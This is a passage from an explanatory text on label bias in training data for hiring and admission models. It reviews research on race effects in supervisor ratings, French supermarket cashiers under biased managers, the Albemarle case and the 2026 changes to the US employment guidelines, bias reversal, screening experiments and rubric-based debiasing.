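One way to look for racial bias is to compare raters of different races. Kraiger and Ford (1985), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings*, combined 74 studies with white raters and 14 with Black raters. Each group of raters favoured employees of its own race, with an average correlation between race and rating of 0.18 for white raters and 0.22 for Black raters. In workplaces, the effect was more likely where Black people were a small share of the workforce.

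Black and white raters often rated different employees, though, so the Black raters may have worked with better Black employees. The result for Black raters also came from only 2,428 employees and combined laboratory experiments with studies of real workplaces. In *Rater-ratee race effects in performance ratings of managers*, Mount, Hazucha and colleagues (1995) found a less symmetrical pattern in a large sample of managers. Black bosses, peers and subordinates all gave higher ratings to managers of their own race, as did white bosses, but white peers did not.

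A better design uses only employees whom both a Black and a white supervisor have rated. Let T be the average true performance of an employee group, and let b be the average error that supervisors of one race make about that group. White supervisors' average rating of Black employees is then T for Black employees plus white supervisors' b for them, and the other three combinations work the same way. Because the same people appear under both supervisors, T cancels when one subtracts one supervisor's ratings from the other's:

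(white supervisors' racial gap) − (Black supervisors' racial gap) = (white supervisors' error in the gap) − (Black supervisors' error in the gap)

Statisticians call the left side an interaction. If it isn't zero, at least one set of supervisors must be wrong about the difference between the groups. A real difference in performance between the groups can't explain it, because both sets of supervisors rated the same employees.

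Sackett and DuBois (1991) applied this design to Army and civilian data and challenged Kraiger and Ford's conclusion. On average, both Black and white supervisors rated white employees higher, so the claim that raters favour their own race did not hold for supervisors. Many personnel psychologists took this as evidence that supervisors' ratings were free of racial bias.

In *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings*, Stauffer and Buckley (2005) reject that belief and draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They note that white employees' ratings hardly depended on the supervisor's race, whereas Black employees received lower ratings from white supervisors than from Black ones. Supervisors of both races may have rated white employees higher, but the gap was larger among white supervisors.

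Stauffer and Buckley are right on the narrow point that a difference in the size of the gap shows that somebody's ratings are biased, but it doesn't show whose. Suppose white supervisors rate white employees 0.4 points higher than Black employees, and Black supervisors rate them 0.1 points higher. These ratings are consistent with any of the following:

| True gap in favour of white employees | White supervisors' error | Black supervisors' error |
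|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | None | 0.30 in favour of Black employees |
| 0.25 | 0.15 in favour of white employees | 0.15 in favour of Black employees |
| 0.10 | 0.30 in favour of white employees | None |
| 0 | 0.40 in favour of white employees | 0.10 in favour of white employees |

Cancelling T makes the design convincing, but it also removes the information needed to choose between the rows. Adding more employees would make the 0.3-point disagreement more certain without narrowing the choice. Agreement between the supervisors would not have shown that they were unbiased either. If both had rated white employees 0.4 points higher, the interaction would be zero whether both were right or both shared the same prejudice.

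Deciding which row of the table applies requires a measure of performance that doesn't come from either supervisor. Mracek (2011), in *Locus of Rater-Ratee Race Effects as Influenced by Rating Source*, compared ratings with walk-through performance tests, in which workers demonstrate or explain how they do parts of the job. Supervisors from the majority group did not mark minority workers down, and both supervisors and peers rated minority workers higher than their test results warranted. This points towards the top of the table, but the evidence is a single master's thesis, and such tests measure what people can do under observation, which may differ from what they do on an ordinary day.

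### Group differences in ratings and in counts

Many more studies have compared the gap between Black and white employees in ratings with the gap in output counts and tests. If supervisors' prejudice causes most of the gap in ratings, the gap should be smaller on measures that don't rely on supervisors.

McKay and McDaniel combined 572 results covering 109,974 American employees. They expressed gaps as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The overall gap was 0.27 in favour of white employees. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of white employees would score above the average Black employee, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The gap was 0.28 for ratings and 0.22 for objective measures.

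Even this small difference depends on one set of studies, which the US Department of Labor ran to validate an employment test, the General Aptitude Test Battery. These studies supplied 34,219 of the employees, mostly in jobs of low or medium complexity. Nearly all their data were ratings, with a gap of 0.40. Without these studies, the gap was 0.21 for both ratings and objective measures.

The match is less exact than it looks, because ratings contain more random error than objective measures, which widens the spread of scores within each group and makes d smaller. After an approximate correction for this error, and still excluding the Department of Labor's data, the gap was 0.33 for ratings and 0.27 for objective measures. The correction assumes that all ratings of a given type are equally reliable, which Zhou and colleagues' results give reason to doubt.

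A fairer comparison looks at one aspect of performance at a time. *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* (Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman, 1986) also used only the 53 samples that had both kinds of measure for the same employees. Overall, it found gaps of 0.21 on objective measures and 0.20 on subjective ones. The table adds results from a 2003 review by Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko, as McKay and McDaniel report them.

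| Aspect of performance | Review | Objective gap (d) | Subjective gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, accidents and complaints | Ford and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Quantity of work | Roth and co-authors | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Quality of work | Roth and co-authors | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Training and job knowledge | Ford and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge | Roth and co-authors | 0.55 | 0.15 |
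| Absence and lateness | Ford and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Absence | Roth and co-authors | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Absence and lateness, single measures | McKay and McDaniel | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Work samples, single measures | McKay and McDaniel | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The objective gap is larger in six of the nine rows, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prejudiced ratings account for most of the measured difference. But some rows are based on little data. The objective figure for quantity of work, for example, comes from three studies with 774 employees in total. A review by Chung-Yan and Cronshaw (2002) also found the opposite, with gaps of 0.30 on subjective measures and 0.12 on objective ones.

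In McKay and McDaniel's data, the size of the gap correlated more strongly with the aspect of performance measured (0.40) than with the choice between ratings and objective measures (0.10). The gap was 0.53 on job knowledge tests but 0.13 on ratings of contextual performance, which means helping colleagues and doing other useful things outside one's assigned duties. It was larger on measures that correlate more with cognitive test scores. For a model-builder, changing the construct can therefore alter the gap in the labels more than replacing supervisor ratings with objective measures would. McKay and McDaniel discuss several possible causes of the gaps, including prejudice and unequal opportunity, but call their explanations largely speculative.

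Similar gaps in ratings and counts don't prove that the ratings are fair. Supervisors may mark some Black employees down out of prejudice and others up to avoid a discrimination claim, so that the errors offset each other in the average. Comparing averages would also miss any difference in what ratings mean for each group. *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, which combined 25 studies, found that ratings followed measured work performance more closely for Black employees than for white ones.

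Output counts may be biased too. Personnel psychologists use the term "opportunity bias" when one group has less chance to do well than another, like the women with small accounts at the second sales company. McKay and McDaniel's data include police forces that assigned Black and white officers to areas with different crime rates, which would affect arrest counts. Roth and co-authors excluded such studies. If an employer gives one group worse assignments, that group's output and ratings will both suffer, so the two measures will agree even though both are biased.

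### French supermarket cashiers

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, found that managers can lower a worker's output count by how they treat the worker. They studied 204 new cashiers on six-month contracts at 34 supermarkets of a French chain. About 28% had North African or sub-Saharan African names, which the researchers used to identify minority workers because asking about ethnicity is illegal in France.

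The study was possible because the chain used a computer program to assign shifts to match expected demand, and new cashiers, unlike senior ones, could not state preferences. Each new cashier therefore worked with different managers on different days for reasons that had little to do with the cashier or the manager. The researchers checked this and found that minority and majority cashiers worked similar hours under equally biased managers.

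An implicit association test measured the managers' bias. In the test, a manager sorts words to the left or right of a screen as fast as possible. In one round, North African names share a side with words such as "incompetent", and in another, French names do. A manager who is faster in the first round presumably associates North African names with bad work. By the usual thresholds, 66% of the managers had a moderate to severe bias against minorities, 20% had a slight one, and 9% had little or none. About 4% favoured minorities.

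Biased managers may also be bad managers in general, so the researchers asked whether minority cashiers lost more than their colleagues did when a more biased manager was on duty. In simplified form, their equation is

performance = cashier effect + β₁ × (minority × manager's bias) + β₂ × manager's bias + shift conditions + error

The cashier effect compares each cashier's work with their own work on other days. β₂ measures how majority cashiers' work changes under a more biased manager, and β₁ measures the extra change for minority cashiers. The table gives β₁ for a manager whose bias is one standard deviation higher.

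| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Extra change for minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being absent | 1.6% | +1.0 percentage point |
| Minutes worked beyond the schedule | About 0 | −3.3 |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |

Minority cashiers worked shorter hours under biased managers mainly because they stayed late less often, and cashiers earned money only for time worked. When absences are included, each standard deviation of manager bias reduced minority cashiers' working time by about 8 minutes a day. The average manager was 1.35 standard deviations from unbiased, so removing the bias would add about 11 minutes to these cashiers' 7.2-hour day and raise their pay by 2.5%.

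Glover and colleagues think that biased managers mostly kept their distance from minority cashiers, who put in less effort as a result. In a later survey, minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers had scanned about 1.5 more items per minute under managers they remembered. Open hostility doesn't seem to be the cause, since minority cashiers did not say that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse breaks, and biased managers were less likely to assign them to cleaning, the least popular task. Only half of the cashiers answered the survey, so this explanation is less secure than the effects themselves.

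The measure of bias is also rough. People who take such a test twice get scores that correlate at only about 0.56, and this noise probably makes the estimated effects too small. Managers took the test an average of 17 months after the shifts in the study, so bad experiences with minority workers could have produced the bias instead of the reverse. The researchers consider this unlikely but can't exclude it, because the near-random schedules determined which managers a cashier worked with but not how those managers formed their attitudes. The effect on time between customers is the least certain of the four under a stricter statistical test.

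### Whether an accurate count can be a biased label

Tills and time clocks recorded the cashiers' work, so nobody had to judge it. An analyst comparing the two groups would have seen no sign of a problem. Majority cashiers served about 162 customers a day by the researchers' estimate, and minority cashiers served 2.8 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On days with unbiased managers, however, minority cashiers served about 14 more customers than majority cashiers, or 9% more. This put the average minority cashier at the 79th percentile of performance, compared with the 53rd over all days. Only 11% of shifts were mainly under unbiased managers, so the estimate rests on a small number of shifts, but it suggests that equal counts concealed unequal ability. Glover and colleagues argue that biased managers lowered minority cashiers' performance, which led the chain to expect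 less of minority applicants and hire only the stronger ones.

Whether the count contains an error depends on what the employer wants to know. If the target is how many customers a cashier serves under the store's present managers, the count is right, there is no label bias, and a model trained on it would make useful staffing forecasts. But the count understates how well minority cashiers work under a manager who treats everyone alike, so as a label for that target it has a construct gap that differs between groups.

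The prejudice affected the work before anyone recorded it, as doctors' prejudice may have done with health costs, so the error isn't assessment bias in either case. Someone who treats the count as a measure of ability could call the error label measurement bias, and choosing between that and a construct gap is as arbitrary as it was for the second sales company.

Years of small accounts could reduce the saleswomen's own ability to manage. The cashiers, by contrast, did better on days with unbiased managers, so they still had the skill. The study of the cashiers can't show whether biased managers also slowed their learning, because a skill they never acquired would be missing on days with unbiased managers too.

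These results weaken two of the earlier tests. Comparing ratings with counts assumes that prejudice affects only the ratings, but a manager who ignores minority cashiers may lower their output and then rate that output accurately. The two-supervisor design assumes that both supervisors observe the same performance. If a Black employee works better for a Black supervisor than for a white one, T no longer cancels, and both supervisors may be accurately reporting what they saw.

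Contract offers, a broader label, would combine the errors from output counts and ratings. The chain offered 30% to 40% of new cashiers a longer contract, based partly on their counts and partly on managers' evaluations. A model trained on those offers could learn both the effect of prejudice on the cashiers' work and any prejudice in the evaluations. The researchers had no data on who got an offer, so they couldn't measure how either affected careers.

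### *Albemarle* and the American guidelines

American courts encountered the problem of bad labels in cases about employment tests. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer whose test screened out Black applicants disproportionately had to show that the test was related to the job. Employers usually did this with a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores perform better. Such a study can mislead if its measure of performance is flawed. *Effect of rater race on conclusions regarding differential prediction* (Rotundo and Sackett, 1999) describes the concern that tests may appear fair to Black employees only because researchers compare the scores with supervisors' ratings, which may be biased.

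In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that used supervisors' ratings to validate employment tests. A North Carolina paper mill had used two general ability tests to decide who could enter its better-paid lines of work, which had long been closed to Black employees. Shortly before the trial, the company hired a psychologist to validate the tests. Supervisors compared employees in pairs and said which one did the better job, and the psychologist checked whether the preferred employees had higher test scores.

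The Court objected that nobody could tell what the supervisors had meant by doing a better job. They might have used different standards, or no stable standard. The Court also faulted the study for relying on experienced, mostly white workers in senior jobs when the tests were for new entrants, and for results that varied across groups of jobs.

The objection concerns both the construct and its assessment. Without a stated definition of good work, no one could check the rankings against it, so any prejudice in them would have been almost impossible to find. The company could not show what its labels measured, and that was enough for the Court to object without finding that the supervisors were prejudiced.

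Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The agencies told employers to develop rating methods and instructions carefully, because subjective evaluations can be biased, and to check every performance measure, including counts, for factors that would unfairly alter any group's scores. This check was particularly important where groups' measured performance differed. Employers could use production rates, error rates, lateness and absence without a full job analysis if they could show that these measures mattered. The French supermarkets' counts would probably have qualified for this exception, and the special warning about group differences would not have applied to them because the two groups' averages were so similar.

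The federal government began to abandon the Guidelines in 2026. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared them unconstitutional, reasoning that they push employers towards race-conscious decisions. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the opinion presumes that selection procedures are job-related and would require employers to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. If courts accepted this, employers would seldom need a validation study, and the quality of the ratings used in one would rarely be at issue.

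The US Office of Personnel Management (2026) then removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules. It kept the requirements that selection procedures be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. The change took effect on July 31. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) describes its practical effect on private employers as limited.

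For private employers, the more important body is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. It also plans to rescind the Guidelines, but National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stressed in July that the plan was a statement of intent and not a change in the law. In the latest reported step, the proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Former agency leaders called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer who relied on the opinion could still face a private lawsuit, because it doesn't bind the courts and *Albemarle* remains a Supreme Court precedent.

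## Past hiring and admission decisions as labels for applicant quality

Ratings and output counts exist only for people an employer has hired. A model that screens applicants has to learn from people who applied, and the easiest label to find is whether the employer hired them. Every past applicant has this label, and employers don't have to wait to see how the person performs. Admission decisions are an equally convenient label for universities.

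Amazon began building programs to rate job applicants' résumés in 2014. According to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters report by Jeffrey Dastin carried by Arab News, the team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned from résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. They gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the programs neutral to these terms, but they might still have discriminated in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017. Its recruiters had looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone.

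People often cite this tool as a model that learned from biased hiring decisions. That may be right, but Dastin's report describes the résumés and not the label, so it's unclear whether the models predicted who got hired or something else.

### What a hire depends on

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Of every 1,000 applicants, the company interviewed about 54, made offers to about 11 and hired about 6. The chance of being hired is therefore a product of three others:

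P(hired) = P(interview) × P(offer | interview) × P(acceptance | offer)

Recruiters decide who gets an interview and the hiring team votes on offers, so assessment bias can enter at either point. The applicant then decides whether to accept. About 5 of the 11 people with offers did not join, and a model trained on hires treats them like the people the company turned down. This mismatch is part of the construct gap, though it mattered little at this company, where Li, Raymond and Bergman got similar results when they used offers as the label.

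Hiring and admission decisions also depend on how many places are available. A company that would hire its twelfth-best applicant in a year with 15 openings will reject the same person in a year with 10. This creates label bias only if groups differ in when or where they apply. If women mostly apply to a department that is recruiting few people this year, fewer of the good applicants among them will be hired, even if every reviewer is fair.

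### Outcomes that exist only for the people hired

An employer could instead use later job performance as the label. Even with the faults of ratings and counts, this is closer to what the employer wants to know. But as with the promoted salespeople, only the people selected have labels, because nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have performed.

It seems obvious that a model trained on a prejudiced manager's hires will be prejudiced too. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, proved that the opposite can happen. They imagine a manager who sees an applicant's recorded features X, such as qualifications, and some unrecorded information U, such as how the person comes across in an interview. From these the manager correctly estimates the applicant's productivity Y, but holds one group (R = 1) to a higher standard, hiring only if

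E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR

Here c is the ordinary bar and τ is how much higher the bar is for the disadvantaged group. The theorem is that as τ rises, E[Y | X, R = 1, hired] rises or stays the same. This expectation is what a model predicts for the disadvantaged group if it learns only from the people hired. People who clear a higher bar are, on average, better than their qualifications suggest, and because the model uses only the qualifications, it adds the difference to its predictions for the whole group.

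Suppose four white and four Black applicants all have the same qualifications, and the four in each group would produce 50, 60, 70 and 80 units a day. The manager can tell at the interview how much each applicant would produce, and hires white applicants who would produce at least 60 units but requires at least 70 from Black applicants.

| What a model could learn to predict | White applicants | Black applicants |
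|---|---|---|
| Chance of being hired | 75% | 50% |
| Output of the people hired | 70 | 75 |
| Output, counting everyone rejected as zero | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| True average output (unknown to the employer) | 65 | 65 |

A model trained on the work output of the people hired would favor the Black applicants. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. A model trained on the hiring decision, or on output data that counts rejected applicants as zero, would reproduce the manager's bias. The way an analyst handles missing outcomes can therefore determine which group benefits.

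Bias reversal depends on several assumptions. The manager must know something useful that is missing from the data, since otherwise the people hired would be no better than their recorded qualifications suggest. The prejudice must take the form of a higher bar, because mistaken beliefs about a group may have other effects. Performance records must be unbiased, because supervisors who underrate Black employees could cancel the effect. The model's inputs must include each applicant's group or other features that identify it. If those features identify it only partly, the effect can go either way. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and no correction for selection.

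Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theorem with records of New York police searches, deleting some to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. The models behaved as the theorem predicts. But the researchers chose which searches to delete by a rule like the one in their theory, so the exercise can't show that real officers or hiring managers follow such a rule.

Another way around selective labels is to use an outcome that can be observed for every applicant. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment, tracked applicants' later employment and found that an AI assessment predicted it substantially better than human recruiters did. However, later employment depends on the decisions of other employers, who may share the same prejudices.

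### A screening model tested in a real company

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment at a multinational company recruiting software engineers. The company trained a program on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive an offer. Every applicant without an offer had a negative label, including those the company had never interviewed. This label resembles the last of the three in the example above, which inherits bias. The number of vacancies affected offers less than usual, because the company made an offer to anyone who passed its interviews.

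Over about a year, the program scored roughly 40,000 new applications and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these applicants automatically got an interview, and human screeners decided about the rest in the usual way. Neither the applicants nor their interviewers knew about the experiment. The screeners chose about half of the applicants left to them, and the guarantee raised the share interviewed by about 30 percentage points. (Most of the others withdrew.)

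Cowgill wanted to know how well these additional interviewees did, meaning the people the program liked but the screeners would have rejected. Their success rate is

(offer rate with the guarantee − offer rate without it) ÷ (interview rate with the guarantee − interview rate without it)

For example, if the guarantee raised the share of applicants interviewed from 50% to 80% and the share receiving offers from 20% to 32%, then 40% of the additional interviewees (12 ÷ 30) would receive offers.

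The additional interviewees were 14% more likely to get an offer than applicants whom both the program and the screeners had chosen, and 18% more likely to accept one. Those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. The gains came from people with unusual backgrounds, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and applicants without a referral or previous experience. Cowgill writes that the program also increased the hiring of women and racial minorities.

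Randomly guaranteeing interviews addresses selective labels at the screening stage, since it produces outcomes for people the screeners would have turned away. It doesn't test whether the interviewers were fair, because their decisions were both the label the program had learned from and the main measure of its success. The productivity figures are more independent of the interviewers, but lines of code are a crude measure of programming and exist only for people who joined.

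### How inconsistent screeners can help

Cowgill attributes the program's success to inconsistency among the screeners. A biased screener occasionally picks someone from a disfavoured group, because of mood or some other accident, and these picks provide evidence of how well such people do. The program can learn from these exceptions and apply what it learns consistently.

Suppose a screener must repeatedly choose whether to interview a graduate of a famous college, who has a 20% chance of passing, or a graduate of a little-known one, who has a 60% chance. The screener usually picks the graduate of the famous college. The program, which sees only who got offers, picks whichever type received more offers per applicant.

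| How often the screener picks the little-known college | Offers per 100 applicants, little-known college | Offers per 100 applicants, famous college | Screener's success rate | Program's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the time | 12 | 16 | 28% | 20% |
| 30% of the time | 18 | 14 | 32% | 60% |

With no exceptions, the program copies the screener. With a few, it is worse than the screener, because it always picks the famous college and so eliminates the lucky exceptions. With slightly more, it switches to the better applicants. If q is how often the screener picks the little-known college, and p₁ and p₀ are the pass rates for the little-known and famous colleges, the program gets the choice right when

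q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀

Here q must exceed 25%. If the pass rates were 50% and 40%, q would have to exceed 44%, so moderate inconsistency reveals large mistakes but not small ones.

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, Cowgill (2019) argues that a model can't learn much from screeners who are too consistent, and warns that experts may therefore produce worse training labels than less consistent judges. On this argument, a model that reproduces an employer's past decisions almost perfectly is a sign that the screeners were too consistent, though the employer might take it as a sign that the model is good.

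Inconsistent screening can't correct prejudice among the interviewers. If the screener in the example chose at random and the interviewers were fair, the little-known college would have 30 offers per 100 applicants and the famous college would have 10. But if the interviewers unfairly failed more than two-thirds of the good applicants from the little-known college, the famous college would still look better.

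In Cowgill's theory, the unrecorded influences on a screener are unrelated to applicants' quality, whereas Rambachan and Roth assume that they include real information about it. An employer would need to know which assumption is closer to the truth before relying on either argument.

### Choosing applicants the model knows least about

Li, Raymond and Bergman found some evidence on whether recruiters use good judgment about things missing from the data. At the company they studied, recruiters saw only what applicants had submitted online, and the company assigned applicants at random to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. The applicants whom strict recruiters let through did no better at interview than those whom lenient recruiters let through. They should have done better if the strict recruiters had been judging such things well.

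The researchers trained their models only on applicants the company had interviewed, and labeled those it hired as positive. They chose not to predict the recruiters' decisions or count everyone without an interview as a failure, because either approach would treat a recruiter's choice as a measure of an applicant's quality.

They compared two models. A standard model picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring model used

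score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

and so favoured people unlike those in its training data, in order to learn about them. Each model picked as many people as the recruiters had, and learned from the results as it went along, although it could do so only for people the company had really interviewed.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
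| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The models' hiring rates are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. The researchers inferred the missing outcomes from similar applicants who did get interviews. This inference is reasonable if recruiters had no useful extra information, and the comparison of strict and lenient recruiters suggests they did not.

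If they had none, one of the conditions for bias reversal was also missing. That fits the result for the standard model. Although the model learned only from selected outcomes, it did not favour Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up 13% of applicants. It more than halved their share of interviews.

The exploring model gives more people a chance but doesn't change how the company judges them. If the hiring team underrates Black applicants, interviewing more of them will produce more labels with the same error, much as extra income labels made the Adult models less fair. Li, Raymond and Bergman acknowledge that hiring decisions may be biased, so they claim only that the models improve decisions by the company's own standard. For a small number of hires, they also had performance ratings and promotions, which were more closely related to the models' scores than to the recruiters' preferences,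 but the evidence is noisy.

### Replacing the text with expert criteria

If better labels are unavailable, researchers can keep the biased ones and limit what the model learns from them. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tried this with 1,112 applications to a large master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17.

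The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then biased them against women by adding a random amount, averaging b points, to each man's score and subtracting a similar amount from each woman's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so at the maximum, men gained an average of five points over women.

A common way to train a model on essays, letters and résumés is to have a language model convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures much of its content. A simpler model then learns to predict scores from the numbers. To measure bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and other signs of gender, and compared the predicted scores. They proved that

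bias with unfair scores = bias with true scores + 2b × (change in the estimated probability that the applicant is male)

The last term, which measures how clearly the embedding reveals gender, was 0.912, close to the maximum of 1. With the true scores, the model favoured the female versions by 0.67 points. The formula therefore predicts that it will favour the male versions by 1.824 − 0.67, or about 1.15 points, at b = 1 and by about 3.9 points at b = 2.5. The measured bias matched the formula almost perfectly.

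The theorem assumes that the model predicts the unfair scores as well as the embedding allows and that, among applicants of the same gender, the unfairness is unrelated to the rest of the application. The experiment satisfied the second assumption because the researchers added the unfairness themselves. Real reviewers might be harsher on women from engineering than on women from teaching, in which case the formula would not hold exactly.

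Removing names and gendered words before making the embeddings did not hide gender. Given a random man and a random woman, a model could still tell which was which about 81% of the time.

The researchers instead worked with the admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 measures. Of these, 335 covered academic record, 39 letters of recommendation, 14 essays and 8 work history. Language models scored every application on each measure, and the final model received only those scores as input. Changing an applicant's apparent gender then made virtually no difference to the prediction.

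The researchers measured the quality of the students each method would admit by averaging the original scores of the 20% of applicants it ranked highest. With ordinary embeddings and b at 2.5, this group contained almost no women, and its quality fell as less qualified men replaced better qualified women. The rubric produced the best and most gender-balanced group of any method they compared, at every level of unfairness. It also did best when they measured quality by grades and admission test scores.

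Models using the embeddings predicted the unfair scores better than the rubric did, but the rubric predicted the original scores better. This illustrates Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result that extra features can make predictions of the true label worse. If the rubric contains nearly everything the officers consider, any other information in the text mostly helps a model predict the unfairness.

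### Whether the rubric has a construct gap of its own

The experiment favoured the rubric in one respect, because the researchers wrote it with the staff of the program whose scores they then used as the truth. So the rubric was likely to contain what those scores reflected. The results show that the rubric can recover the officers' judgment after someone distorts it. The study did not follow students far enough to show whether the officers' criteria identify the applicants who would do best in the program or afterwards. Grades are an imperfect check on this, since the rubric includes them.

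A rubric can therefore have a construct gap, and the gap can differ between groups. If the staff forgot to include something that matters, such as persistence after a late start, the model could not use it, even if an essay described it clearly. People who had fewer chances to take advanced mathematics would also do worse on measures that reward it. Because the criteria are written down, people can argue about them more easily than about an embedding.

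Isley and colleagues also point out that unfair labels can still distort how much weight each criterion gets. If women do more public service, scores biased against women will make public service look less valuable than it is. In their experiment, the share of women stayed stable anyway, but a rubric with more criteria that differ by gender might do worse.

Their 0.67-point result also suggests a different explanation for Amazon's tool. The embedding model favoured women even when trained on the true scores, while a model that also had the rubric showed almost no such preference. The embeddings probably missed some qualifications related to gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. Isley and colleagues suggest that Amazon's models may similarly have penalised the word "women's" because they lacked job-relevant information. The reported facts about the tool fit this explanation as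 well as they fit biased hiring decisions.

### Résumés that differ in age but not in quality

Isley and colleagues added the unfairness to their labels themselves, so they knew how large it was. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) used real decisions for which the amount of discrimination was also known, at least approximately. The decisions came from an audit study, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that are comparable except for one characteristic. Neumark, Burn and Button had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings for sales, administrative, cleaning and security jobs in 11 American cities. The fictitious applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old.

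Employers called back 2,505 of 13,401 younger applicants (19%) and 3,587 of 25,532 middle-aged and older ones (14%). In ordinary hiring records, the younger applicants might have been better. Here the researchers had made the résumés equally good, and employers received comparable résumés from different age groups for the same jobs. The researchers could therefore attribute the difference to how employers treated age rather than to differences in résumés or vacancies.

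With equal résumés, one can also work out how many labels to change. Sariola and colleagues repeatedly switched one younger applicant's label from callback to no callback and one older applicant's from no callback to callback, until both groups had the same callback rate. With the totals above, this takes about 408 changes in each group and leaves both with a rate of 15.6%.

Choosing which labels to change is harder. The researchers trained a model to predict callbacks and used it to estimate how each applicant's chances would differ at another age. They meant to change the labels that age had most likely determined. However, the procedure they printed picks the older applicants for whom being younger would have helped least, which seems to be the reverse of what they intended.

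They then tested a common remedy: deleting some older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups have equal callback rates. They measured fairness by the difference in false positive rates between the age groups, where the false positive rate is the share of applicants labelled "no callback" whom the model would call back. The table shows the results for a random forest, a standard model that combines many decision trees. A positive number means the model favours younger applicants.

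| Training data | Labels used for testing | Younger minus older false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +0.038 |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Original | −0.031 |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Corrected | +0.042 |
| Corrected labels | Corrected | +0.017 |

After deletion, the model favoured younger applicants on the corrected labels, although deletion had seemed to work on the original labels, where the model slightly favoured older applicants. A neural network trained in the same way favoured younger applicants by 0.095. Training on corrected labels reduced the random forest's difference by 60%, from 0.042 to 0.017.

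These results are good evidence that the result of a fairness test can reverse when the labels change, but weaker evidence for the correction method. The model trained on corrected labels had an advantage because the researchers had corrected the test labels by the same method. Changing different labels could have given different false positive rates. The models also predicted callbacks poorly. They ranked an applicant who got a callback above one who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

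Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they still don't know any applicant's true quality, which doesn't exist for fictitious people. Their labels record whether an employer was interested enough to call. Equalising the callback rates removes a difference between age groups but doesn't make a callback a better measure of who can do the job. A company also couldn't safely use this method on its own hiring records, because its real applicants may differ in quality by age, so equal callback rates might not be fair.

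## How the two errors were told apart in these cases

The table sets the labels from all the cases side by side.

| Label | Target construct | Recorded construct | Who or what assessed it | How the error varied by group | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care costs | Health need | Medical spending | Insurers' claims records | Understated Black patients' need | Other measures of the same patients' health |
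| Oximeter readings | Oxygen in arterial blood | Same as the target | The device | Missed low oxygen more often in darker skin | Blood samples from the same patients |
| Tweet annotations | Offensiveness in context | Offensiveness of the bare text | Paid workers | Harsher on African American English | Extra information about the same tweets |
| Income | Skill or contribution | Annual income | Employers' pay decisions, survey answers | Understated women's output in some countries | Pay compared with output across firms |
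| Promotion at sales firms | Managerial ability | Largely sales performance | Managers | Unknown | Later sales of the promoted workers' subordinates |
| Ratings of potential | Future contribution | Same as the target, in principle | Supervisors | Too low for women | Later performance ratings |
| Ratings of performance | Job performance | Performance as the supervisor saw it | Supervisors | Black and white supervisors disagreed | Two supervisors for the same employee |
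| Cashiers' output | Output under fair managers | Output under present managers | Tills and time clocks | Understated minority cashiers | Different managers for the same cashier |
| Job offers to engineers | Productivity | Success at interview | Interviewers | Not measured | Interviews guaranteed at random |
| Callbacks | Applicant quality | Employer's interest | Employers | Too few for older applicants | Comparable résumés with different ages |
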